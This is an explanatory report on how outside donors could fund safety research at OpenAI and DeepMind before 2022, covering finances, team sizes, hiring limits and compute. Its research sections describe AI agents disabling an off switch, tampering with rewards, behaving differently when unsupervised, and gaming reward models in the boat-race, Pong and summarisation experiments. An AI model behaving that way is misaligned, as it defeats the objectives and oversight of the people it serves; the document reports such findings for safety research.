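# Funding safety researchers inside OpenAI and DeepMind before 2022

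## What did it mean to fund safety work inside a frontier lab?

In the second half of the 2010s, OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best-known organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Both were frontier labs, which train AI systems at or near the most capable level of their time. Each also employed a safety team, a small group of researchers whose main task was to prevent advanced AI from acting against human intentions. Philanthropists who worried about the same problem gave mostly to universities and independent institutes. Funding safety work inside a frontier lab meant paying, directly or indirectly, for research that people did among the lab's staff, using its models and computers.

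Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. It became famous in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company and later became known for its GPT language models.

The safety teams' main worry was that a capable system would pursue the objective its designers had written down rather than the one they intended. In 2017 DeepMind released a set of small grid worlds to test for this behaviour, including one in which an algorithm could learn to disable its own off switch. Its researchers later studied reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that computes its reward instead of doing its task. Part of OpenAI's work was on how people could judge the output of a system whose work was too complicated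 for them to check. One approach was to have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Security, content moderation and product policy were separate jobs.

### Who paid for the labs

Donations funded OpenAI at first. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) named six individuals, among them Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and three organisations, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Most of the billion never arrived as donations. OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* reports $137 million in cash, about a seventh of the pledge, plus computing credits and discounts worth $1.8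 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* are consistent with this, showing contributions that total about $133 million for 2016 to 2020.

By early 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company in which investors could earn returns up to a ceiling. The nonprofit kept control. According to OpenAI's *Form 990* for that year, the purpose was to "rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* recounts that Microsoft pledged $1 billion around the same time and provided its Azure cloud services. Contributions to the nonprofit then fell from $33.6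 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021.

DeepMind had a single backer for the whole period. Google bought the company in 2014 for £400 million, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020). DeepMind's *Directors’ report* for 2015 lists Google Ireland Holdings as the sole owner and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as the ultimate owner. DeepMind's revenue, £102.8 million in 2018 and £265.5 million in 2019, came from other companies in the same group, so Alphabet was in effect both owner and customer. That revenue rose to £826 million in 2020 (DeepMind, *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements*, 2021) and £1,365 million in 2021 (DeepMind, *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements*, 2022).

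Before that jump the company ran large losses, and Google covered them. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) reports a loss of £470.2 million for 2018, when staff alone cost £398 million. DeepMind's *Directors’ Report* for 2017 records Google's written assurance that it would support the company for at least another twelve months. In 2019 Google waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan.

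The table compares the two labs' yearly expenses. OpenAI's figures come from the nonprofit's tax filings. DeepMind's come from its accounts for 2017 and, for the last two years, from its *Directors' Report* (2020).

| Year | OpenAI nonprofit | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | £164 million |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | £334 million |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | £568 million |
| 2019 | $3.3 million | £717 million |

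In 2019, a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, took over most of OpenAI's work. OpenAI did not shrink that year, but the nonprofit's filing leaves out the company's spending. A search found no published figure for what OpenAI LP spent before 2022, so OpenAI's spending can be compared with DeepMind's only through 2018.

A donation of $1 million would have covered a much smaller share of spending at OpenAI or DeepMind than at a university safety group. It equalled about 3.5 per cent of OpenAI's expenses in 2017 and 1.9 per cent in 2018. DeepMind's expenses in 2018 were about $690 million at the exchange rate Bloomberg used for the loss, so $1 million was about 0.14 per cent of them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, spent around $2 million in 2019, so the same donation would have covered about half of its spending that year.

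These shares understate what a million could do for a safety team, which was only a small part of either lab, but it is hard to say by how much. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* breaks down the expenses in OpenAI's filing for 2018 into $15.4 million for pay and benefits and $36.1 million for everything else, with no separate line for safety.

### The outside funders

An outside funder here means a donor or foundation that neither owned nor ran the lab. The largest in AI safety was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which made the subject a focus area in 2016. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists among its grants $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, and $30 million to OpenAI. Musk, who was an insider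 at OpenAI as its co-chair until 2018, also gave $10 million as an outside funder through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that passed the money on as grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund for donors in the effective altruism movement, opened in 2017 and by 2020 was giving more and more to individuals, but a search found no reliable total for its AI safety grants before 2022. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, gave $15–20 million in 2021, much of it for AI safety. On these figures, outside funders together probably spent tens of millions of dollars in a year of high spending, well below DeepMind's staff costs for 2018.

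### Why a donor might prefer a lab to a university

Universities were the obvious place to fund safety research, because professors publish freely, train students and do not answer to a company racing to build the technology. The best public case for funding a lab instead is the page on which Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its grant to OpenAI. OpenAI staff reviewed the text before publication, so it records what the funder was willing to say in front of its grantee.

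Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to organisations outside academia and government that were explicitly working toward "transformative AI" (its term for AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution), advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, while a third company, Vicarious, published too little for it to tell. It expected such organisations to be essential for creating a setting in which people could do technical safety research effectively, especially if industry gained on academia as AI progressed. It also thought that safety work done there would raise the standing of safety research as a whole and improve the careers open to people who wanted to pursue it. If transformative AI ever looked close, it expected the labs to help shape policy discussions.

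Open Philanthropy noted on the same page that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art. A general-purpose donation would therefore largely pay for making AI more capable, unless the donor could steer it or gain something else from the relationship. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership and a say in OpenAI's approach to safety, and considered the money itself secondary.

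### The timing argument

Timing was another of Open Philanthropy's reasons. It thought its work on AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came sooner than expected, "within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner". In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than organisations devoted only to reducing risk. If powerful AI comes soon, the organisations already leading the field will probably build it, with the staff and habits they have by then.

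Funding that takes years to produce results is less useful if transformative AI arrives soon. A donor who pays for a five-year doctorate starting in 2017 gets a trained researcher in 2022. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, that researcher will have worked for five years, while someone a lab hired in 2018 will have worked for nine. If it arrives in 2050, the difference hardly matters, and the professor who supervised the doctorate may have trained a dozen others by then.

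How much weight this deserves depends on the odds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a grant for work inside a lab is worth 3 units if powerful AI comes early and 1 if it comes late, while the same grant to a university is worth 1 if early and 2 if late. Write *p* for the probability of an early arrival. The lab grant has the higher expected value when

3*p* + (1 − *p*) > *p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which holds when *p* is greater than one third. A donor could thus think late arrival more likely and still favour the lab.

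The result depends on the figure of 3. Using it means assuming that a lab which is important in one year will still be important later, and Open Philanthropy was unsure enough of this to make it a question for its own follow-up. Staff can also leave. According to Timelines Wiki, Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started a rival lab, Anthropic. A donor who had paid for influence at OpenAI would have lost part of the investment, though one who had backed particular researchers might not have considered it a loss. More seriously, using the 3 also means assuming that the grant changes what happens inside the lab. If the lab would have done the same research anyway, the right number is close to zero, however soon powerful AI arrives.

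### Three instruments and one test

Besides giving a lab money for general purposes, an outside funder had three ways to expand safety work there. A *fellowship* pays a named researcher or trainee for a fixed term, and the recipient may work in a lab during that term or join one afterwards. A *secondment* places a researcher inside a lab while another institution, such as a university, still employs and pays them. A *condition* is a requirement that the funder attaches to its money: a seat on the board, a restriction of the money to safety research, or a minimum number of safety staff.

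The test for each is *additionality*, the amount of safety work that happens because of the money and would not have happened without it:

additionality = safety work with the money − safety work without it.

Suppose a lab plans to employ ten safety researchers and a donor offers to pay for two. The donor has added two researchers if the lab ends up with twelve, but none if it keeps to ten and spends the savings on faster chips, even though the grant pays two researchers' salaries. Economists call this *fungibility*. When someone else pays for something a recipient had already planned to buy, the recipient can spend its own money elsewhere. An earmark does not prevent this, because the lab can spend the grant on safety researchers as required and cut its own spending on them by the same amount.

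Nobody can observe the second term of the formula, so evidence about it has to be indirect, such as a lab's hiring plans before the grant or what it did when the grant ended. The relevant evidence also depends on the instrument. For a fellowship, the question is whether the fellow would have gone into safety research anyway, or took a post that the lab would otherwise have filled with someone just as good. A secondment moves a researcher who already has a job, so any work lost at the home institution has to be subtracted from the work gained at the lab. If a researcher does one unit of useful safety work a year at a university and one and a half in a lab, a year's secondment adds half a unit.

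A funder's condition adds something only if it requires what the lab would not have done anyway. The lab must also want the money enough to accept the terms. That was more plausible at OpenAI in 2017, when it relied on donations, than at DeepMind, where Google was covering losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

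## How large were the safety teams, and what limited their hiring?

In mid-2017 OpenAI's safety team had two members, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. In an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said he expected a third researcher to join within weeks. He put OpenAI's whole staff at about 55, so the team made up about 4 per cent of the lab.

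Neither lab published a regular count of its safety staff, and a search found no figure for either team in 2016 or 2021. Information for the years between comes mostly from interviews in which staff spoke to possible recruits. The staff had no obvious reason to misstate the size of their teams, but they defined safety work differently, and most gave no total.

### OpenAI's teams

By May 2020 OpenAI had at least four safety teams. Danny Hernandez, a researcher on Foresight, which measured trends in AI progress, described the others to Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020) in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. Christiano led Reflection, which studied how a system could learn from human feedback and stay in line with what people want. The Clarity team worked on interpretability, trying to find out what happens inside a neural network. Another team studied safe exploration,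 or how a system can learn about its surroundings without doing damage. Hernandez didn't say how many people worked on the four teams, but he mentioned three physicists on Foresight.

It is debatable whether Foresight should count as a safety team. OpenAI called it one, and it supplied measurements to the policy staff. But it also studied how language models improve as they grow, which helps anyone trying to build a better one. Hernandez thought that better prediction made a lab both safer and more capable, and that the two were hard to separate. A strict definition would probably exclude Foresight.

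The Reflection team had seven members at the end of 2020, according to an OpenAI employee who counted them in 2022. The same employee estimated that OpenAI in 2022 had about 30 researchers working on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), 100 on capabilities and 15 on policy. Researchers made up around half the organisation, which implies a total staff of roughly 290, with about 10 per cent working on alignment.

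The increase from seven to 30 in less than two years must partly reflect a wider definition. The seven belonged to a single team. The 30 included people who worked on the behaviour of models that OpenAI had already released, as well as people who worked on systems too capable for humans to supervise. The figures don't show how much of the increase comes from this difference.

Headcounts also don't reflect how people divided their time. In 2017 Amodei spent part of his time on strategy and on research only loosely related to safety, so the team of two amounted to less than two full-time researchers. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was spending half his time on safety but could easily be left off a list of team members.

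### DeepMind's teams

DeepMind had a technical team for AGI safety from 2016. Jan Leike joined it after about six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which followed a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said the team was "very small" when he applied and still did not have many people in March 2018, but he gave no number.

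By the end of 2019 the team had roughly three subteams, which Leike described in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019):

- The incentive theory group modelled what an AI system would have reason to do in different situations.
- The agent analysis group took some of DeepMind's most advanced systems and tried to work out how they reached their decisions, both by watching their behaviour and by looking inside their neural networks.
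- The agent alignment group, which Leike led, worked on reward modelling. One system learns to predict how people would judge a piece of behaviour, and a second system trains on those predictions.

Leike compared the arrangement to a portfolio, since nobody knew which approach would succeed. DeepMind had separate teams for ethics and policy. Researchers elsewhere in the company worked on fairness, interpretability, proving properties of neural networks, and making networks robust to inputs designed to fool them. The size of DeepMind's safety staff depends on whether one counts only the three subteams or also many of these people.

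The earliest number found for DeepMind dates from 2024, when the leaders of its safety work called anything between 30 and 50 defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. They excluded staff who worked on the safety of present-day products or on robustness. They also said that the teams had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by a further 37 per cent so far in 2024. Dividing by both growth rates gives an estimate for the start of 2023:

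30 ÷ (1.39 × 1.37) ≈ 16

50 ÷ (1.39 × 1.37) ≈ 26

The range of 16 to 26 was calculated from other figures, and nobody at DeepMind reported it. Its main weakness is that the team boundaries changed. The 2024 figure covers the AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety groups, which developed out of the earlier Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams. The leaders also calculated growth using a boundary they admitted was arbitrary, which may not match the one used for either the 30 or the 50.

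The start of 2023 is also a year after the period this report covers. DeepMind advertised several safety posts in May 2022, so the team was probably smaller at the end of 2021. If it had grown by 38 per cent in every earlier year too, it would have had 11 to 19 members at the start of 2022, 8 to 14 at the start of 2021 and 3 to 5 at the start of 2018. The constant growth rate is only illustrative, though the 2018 range fits Leike's description of a small team.

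| Date | Lab | Safety staff | Who is in the count | Whole lab | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | OpenAI | 2, with a third due | Technical safety team | About 55 | Amodei, in Wiblin |
| March 2018 | DeepMind | "Not that many", no number | Technical safety team | Not given | Leike, in Wiblin and Harris |
| December 2019 | DeepMind | Three subteams, no number | Technical AGI safety team | Not given | Leike, in Future of Life Institute |
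| May 2020 | OpenAI | At least 3 on one of four teams | Physicists on Foresight | Not given | Hernandez, in Koehler and colleagues |
| End of 2020 | OpenAI | 7 | Reflection only | Not given | OpenAI employee, looking back from 2022 |
| 2022 | OpenAI | About 30 | Alignment researchers | About 290 (arithmetic) | OpenAI employee's estimate |
| Start of 2023 | DeepMind | 16 to 26 (arithmetic) | As in 2024 | Not given | Worked back from 2024 |
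| 2024 | DeepMind | 30 to 50 | AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety | Not given | DeepMind's safety leaders |

None of the people who described DeepMind's safety team said how many people worked at the company, so the team's share of the staff is unknown. It must have been small, given the size of DeepMind's wage bill.

Adding OpenAI's seven to the illustrative range for DeepMind gives 15 to 21 people at the start of 2021. Including OpenAI's three other safety teams would raise the total, perhaps to about 30. These estimates vary widely, but a donor who caused ten additional hires would have increased any of these totals substantially.

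### The departures of 2020 and 2021

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its first safety lead, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a new project, which became Anthropic. He had risen from the two-person team to vice president of research, where he set the lab's direction together with Sutskever, and he had helped to build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Mira Murati took over research, product and partnerships, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that making AI safer was a key part of her new role.

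OpenAI did not name the colleagues. In a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, readers compiled a list from Twitter announcements, LinkedIn profiles and one another's reports. It included Chris Olah, who had led interpretability research; Jack Clark, the head of policy; Jacob Jackson, who left for a project of his own; and Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. According to a later comment, about 90 per cent of those discussed were at Anthropic, along with a few other former OpenAI safety staff. The thread is good evidence of who left, but it is not an official record and does not show which of them counted as safety staff.

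The losses affected some teams more than others. Most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped. Several members of Olah's former team stayed, but most of them moved to other subjects. Foresight lost at least Henighan, one of its three physicists. Four of Reflection's seven members were still at OpenAI in 2022, and none of the seven had gone to Anthropic. Christiano left separately in early 2021, and OpenAI later renamed his old group the Alignment team.

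People disagree about how badly the split damaged safety work at OpenAI. A list of Reflection's members suggests that the core of the alignment work survived. Critics replied that many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but held other jobs, often in engineering, and that a substantial number of them left with Amodei. Both claims can be true, because a list of safety team members would not include an engineer who cared about safety but built general training software.

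Leike, who headed one of DeepMind's three subteams, left in June 2020 and had joined OpenAI by early 2021 to lead its alignment team. Around the end of 2020, DeepMind recruited Rohin Shah, who had just finished his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and wrote a widely read newsletter on alignment research.

These moves make it harder for an outside funder to judge what a grant achieved. When OpenAI hired Leike, its team grew by one and DeepMind's shrank by one. A donor who had paid for his post could have pointed to the hire as a result, but the two labs together would have had the same number of safety researchers as before.

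### Who decided on a hire

OpenAI chose to stay small at first. Amodei, who then led the safety team, said OpenAI tried to hire "just the people that we want the most", and he named this as one of the main differences from DeepMind. He gave much of the credit for recruitment to Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and took little part in it himself except in hiring for safety.

Informal routes into OpenAI were still open in 2020. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that OpenAI never advertised his job or wrote a description for it. He met an employee, the two talked more and more often, and the employee eventually became his manager. OpenAI also ran a Fellows programme for people with technical careers in other fields. Informal hiring can create a post for an unusual candidate, but it favours people who know someone on the staff.

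By 2022 OpenAI's leadership controlled staffing and resources, while researchers largely chose their own research directions. The employee who estimated the headcounts expected leadership to welcome any sufficiently talented researcher who wanted to lead new alignment work. Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of that statement, so it is reasonable evidence of the lab's public attitude. It gives little indication of how many posts they would have approved if ten such people had applied.

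At DeepMind, all three founders interviewed Leike, which he called atypical and attributed to the safety team being so new. Applicants normally also took the "DeepMind quiz", which covered computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning. Safety researchers therefore had to meet the company's general standards as well as the safety team's.

The process was more standardised by May 2022, a few months after the period considered here. Safety applicants took the same technical interviews used across DeepMind. Shah was by then helping to run the hiring, but said the recruiters probably knew more about that stage than he did. He and his colleagues kept some discretion. They screened applications for a real interest in alignment, and he could imagine hiring someone who was weak at coding but excellent at conceptual reasoning.

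The posts were in London, and company policy at DeepMind did not allow fully remote work, though DeepMind helped foreign recruits with visas. Shah agreed that the team lost a lot of potential talent because of this. But he thought people were more productive when they worked in the same building, and he was not convinced enough by the case for remote work to ask for an exception.

Timing also limited hiring. In 2022 the team promised to consider applications that arrived by the end of May and did not expect to hold another hiring round that year. Start dates could be up to a year away, which helped students about to graduate. But someone who decided in September to move into safety research might have had to wait until the following spring. In 2025 the team again expected only one public round, although by then most posts could also be in San Francisco or Mountain View.

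Some of these rules may have been in force before 2022, but only the founders' interviews and the quiz are documented from Leike's time. A donor could not have changed any of them by paying a salary, because the candidate would still have had to pass DeepMind's interviews and move to London.

### What kept the teams small

A lab's safety hires in a year cannot exceed the smallest of three numbers: the posts that management approves (*P*), the qualified people willing to take them (*C*), and the newcomers whom the existing team can supervise (*S*). In symbols,

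hires ≤ min(*P*, *C*, *S*).

More money mainly raises *P*, because it lets management approve more posts. Higher pay may also raise *C*. Suppose a lab has four approved posts, two suitable candidates and room to supervise five newcomers. It hires two people, and would still hire two if a donor paid for four more posts.

#### Money

Lack of money is a poor explanation for the size of DeepMind's safety team. Ten more researchers, at an illustrative $500,000 a year each, would have cost $5 million, or about 0.7 per cent of DeepMind's expenses in 2018. Google was already covering far larger losses, and it paid for the safety team year after year. In 2025 one of the team's leaders was unsure whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on the team. His comparison excluded Open Philanthropy's two largest AI grants, to OpenAI and the Center for Security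 and Emerging Technology, as well as related research by other teams at Google.

The same $5 million would have been almost a tenth of OpenAI's expenses in 2018, when it still depended on donations. A lack of money could therefore have limited safety hiring there until Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, but no direct evidence shows that it did. Amodei did not mention a shortage of funds when Wiblin asked him whether hiring had been difficult, although he also declined to give budget figures.

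Leike was more explicit in 2018, when Wiblin and Harris asked him whether people should earn money to donate to AI safety. He replied that the talent gap was so much larger than the funding gap that he "wouldn't really worry about putting more money into this area". He was speaking of technical AI safety as a whole, but his employer was funded by its owner, and a researcher at a small charity might have answered differently.

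Individual donors received similar advice in both 2019 and 2020, when the most detailed public guidance on AI safety giving was that personal gifts could hardly help either lab's safety team, because OpenAI was well funded and its safety team was part of a larger organisation, while DeepMind belonged to Google. The guidance recommended both as excellent places to apply for a job. It could draw on budgets and cash reserves for most charities, but had no such figures for the two safety teams. The advice is sound for a gift of a few thousand dollars, but it leaves open what a foundation could have achieved with tens of millions and a say in the lab's decisions.

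#### Approved posts

The labs could have paid for more safety researchers, but they may not have wanted to. In 2022 OpenAI had roughly three capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher. Leike had argued in 2018 that anyone who could do machine learning research had all the skills needed for safety research, because both require the same tools. If he was right, a lab that could recruit a hundred capabilities researchers could also have found more than 30 people able to work on alignment, either by hiring them or by moving existing staff.

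The gap may exist because management gave priority to capabilities or because few capabilities researchers wanted to switch to safety, and the ratio alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. In 2022, some of OpenAI's capabilities staff expected powerful AI to be far off and doubted that anyone could usefully reduce the risk yet. Others were sympathetic but thought safety was outside their expertise.

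A search found no public record of how many safety posts either lab approved in any year before 2022, or of how long those posts stayed open. A list of vacancies would be the decisive evidence of what limited hiring. Posts that stood empty for months would show that candidates were scarce, while a team that wanted to hire several of the candidates for each post would have been limited by the number of posts.

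#### Qualified candidates

The best substitute for such a list is Leike's account of DeepMind in 2018. He said the team was "most talent constrained" in hiring people with doctorates in machine learning. It wanted more people with a doctorate or equivalent experience, but too few people with that background were also excited about working on safety. This implies that DeepMind would have created posts for suitable people, or already had posts it could not fill. Leike was talking to possible applicants, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage, and he spoke for only one lab at one moment.

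Leike said that companies at the time would "throw money" at anyone with a doctorate in machine learning, so safety teams had to compete for researchers with the rest of the industry as well as with universities. Higher salaries might have attracted some candidates who cared mainly about pay, but they would have done less about the lack of interest in safety that he described.

At the end of 2019 DeepMind wanted research engineers, who build and run experiments, as well as research scientists. A master's degree or practical experience could be enough for an engineer. In May 2020 Hernandez said that Foresight "really" needed research engineers too. Because a doctorate was less important for this work, more people could qualify and training them took less time.

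By 2022 DeepMind had so many applications that, before interviews, it had to filter out people who showed no interest in alignment. The team expected competition for the posts but said that people often overestimated what it was looking for. Applications were no longer scarce, although this doesn't establish how many came from people the team would have hired. The competition is consistent with a limit on the number of posts.

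In 2025 DeepMind's safety team called people "by far" its biggest bottleneck. Its leader guessed that, for small increases, a given percentage rise in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage rise in computing power. Either a shortage of candidates or a shortage of approved posts could explain this, though readers often assume the first. The claim appeared in a recruitment notice, three years after the period at issue. It is therefore weak evidence that people were scarcer than computing power before 2022, and almost no evidence of whether the missing people were unwilling, unqualified or not offered jobs.

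#### People able to supervise

New researchers need guidance from experts, whose time Hernandez called a very limited resource. He suggested to Koehler and colleagues that one could define an AI researcher as someone whose work an expert is willing to oversee for at least an hour a week. A beginner might start with half an hour of advice on what to learn over the next three months. If the results were interesting, the conversations would become monthly, then fortnightly, then weekly, until the beginner in effect worked for the expert.

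Useful supervision takes more than an hour-long meeting each week, because the senior researcher has to follow the work closely enough to notice when it is going wrong. A team of two that could find ten hours a week for meetings might therefore still be unable to oversee ten people. In 2018 Leike already had more to do than he could manage and had to stop himself from taking on everything that needed doing. He also observed that people who tried to become independent safety researchers early in their careers tended not to succeed, which suggests that guidance was hard to replace.

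DeepMind's experience gives a rough idea of how fast a safety team can grow. The team's leader warned in 2025 that if staff grew by more than about 25 per cent in a short enough time, the last person hired could do more harm than good. The team evidently managed growth of 37 to 39 per cent spread over a year, and at 38 per cent a team doubles in a little over two years. These figures come from a team with dozens of members and can't be applied to a very small one, because OpenAI's third safety researcher alone increased its team by half.

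Supervision had become less scarce by then. About ten members of DeepMind's team did substantial mentoring outside the company, and in one year they supervised around 50 external researchers, who produced some 25 papers. The team may not have been able to do this in 2018, when it had far fewer experienced members and there were fewer organised programmes to send them students.

If supervision was what most limited hiring in those early years, when a researcher was hired mattered more than how much the hire cost. An extra researcher hired in 2018 could have been supervising others by 2020. In a team that grew by 38 per cent a year because each member helped to train the next, one extra person at the start of 2018 would have meant three to four extra people by the start of 2022, while an extra hire in 2021 at the same salary would have added only one.

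## Who controlled the compute and the models that safety research needed?

OpenAI and DeepMind provided the computers their safety teams used and decided who could use their largest models. In 2017 this hardly mattered, because a useful safety experiment could run on a single rented machine. By 2020 OpenAI's safety researchers were further training the lab's unreleased language models, which had billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

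### Experiments that anyone could run

DeepMind's grid worlds are the clearest example of safety research that needed almost no compute. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses boards of at most 10 by 10 cells, on which an agent (the program that is learning) moves one cell at a time. The worlds cover eight safety problems, including whether an agent behaves differently when a supervisor is absent and whether it does damage while it is still learning.

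The agent sees a reward and learns to maximise it. The researchers also calculate a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measures what they wanted it to do. In the boat race world, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The researchers want it to complete laps, but it can earn just as much by repeatedly stepping off one tile and back onto it. The hidden score, which measures progress around the track, then stays near zero. The two scores are the same in four of the eight problems, where the difficulty comes from something else, such as a lake of lava that has moved since training.

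Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms. After some tuning, both collected the visible reward well but did badly on the hidden score where it differed from the visible reward. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had a way to handle an objective it could not observe. The experiment made the problems concrete and easy to measure, but it could not show how often more capable systems would have them.

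The networks had two layers of 100 nodes, and so tens of thousands of parameters, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion. Each agent trained for a million steps, and the team repeated the training 20 times from different random starting points, which an ordinary computer could handle. DeepMind also published the code, and *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) reused one of the worlds, in which a robot must cross an island without touching the water. A donor could have paid for such work at any university without asking DeepMind for anything.

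### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to do things that people can recognise as good but cannot easily define in a formula. It has three steps:

1. The system produces several outputs, such as video clips of a robot moving or summaries of a text, and people say which they prefer.
2. A second neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every output a numerical score.
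3. The policy, which is the network that acts or writes, trains by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers can then ask people to compare the improved outputs and repeat the steps. A policy may need millions of judgements during training, more than any group of people could supply, but the reward model can provide them after learning from a few thousand human ones.

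The best-known early version came from a joint project of the two labs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected scores to choices with a formula that statisticians had used since the 1950s. Write *R*(A) for the total reward that the model predicts over clip A, and *R*(B) for the total over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

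P(A preferred to B) = exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))].

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A is one point ahead, it is 73 per cent, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88 per cent. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. When the model gives clip A a probability of 73 per cent, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a wrong prediction changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

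### Robots and Atari games, 2017

Three researchers at OpenAI and three at DeepMind wrote the paper. They hired contractors to compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors usually needed three to five seconds for each answer. Each experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the system sees the true reward, with 700 comparisons. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the method matched or beat ordinary training on some of them but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. The researchers ran each experiment with human feedback only once, so these results are less certain than they look. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, using 900 comparisons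 and less than an hour of feedback.

One failure occurred when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score, so the rallies went on and on. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and the policy exploited the gap. The team concluded that people had to keep giving feedback during training.

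This research was cheap. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with one Nvidia K80 graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most neural networks. The machine cost about $700 a month, so Christiano and colleagues estimated the compute at about $25 per run. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage added about $36. A graduate student's research budget could have covered dozens of runs at roughly $61 each. The labs mainly contributed the researchers' time and experience.

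### Summaries, 2020

OpenAI's Reflection team then applied the method to language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, these models had learned to predict the next piece of text from 200 to 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further for a particular purpose, to summarise Reddit posts.

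Labellers compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. The reward model used the same kind of formula as in 2017, with one score for each whole summary. In the reinforcement learning step, the researchers subtracted a penalty if the policy moved too far from the model it had started as:

total reward = *r* − β × log(*p* / *q*).

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *p* is the probability that the policy now writes this summary, *q* is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the main runs β was 0.05, so a summary that had become 1,000 times more likely would lose about 0.35 points. The penalty makes the policy less likely to produce text that is unlike the reward model's training data and might score too highly.

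In 61 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better still, partly because its summaries were longer, but after a correction for length people still preferred them about 65 per cent of the time.

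Two further experiments matter more for safety. In one, the team deliberately trained policies harder and harder against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher reward model scores went with lower human ratings. This is the problem from the grid worlds, in a language model close to the state of the art.

In the other, the team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling the comparison data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. The researchers needed a family of similar pretrained models to measure this.

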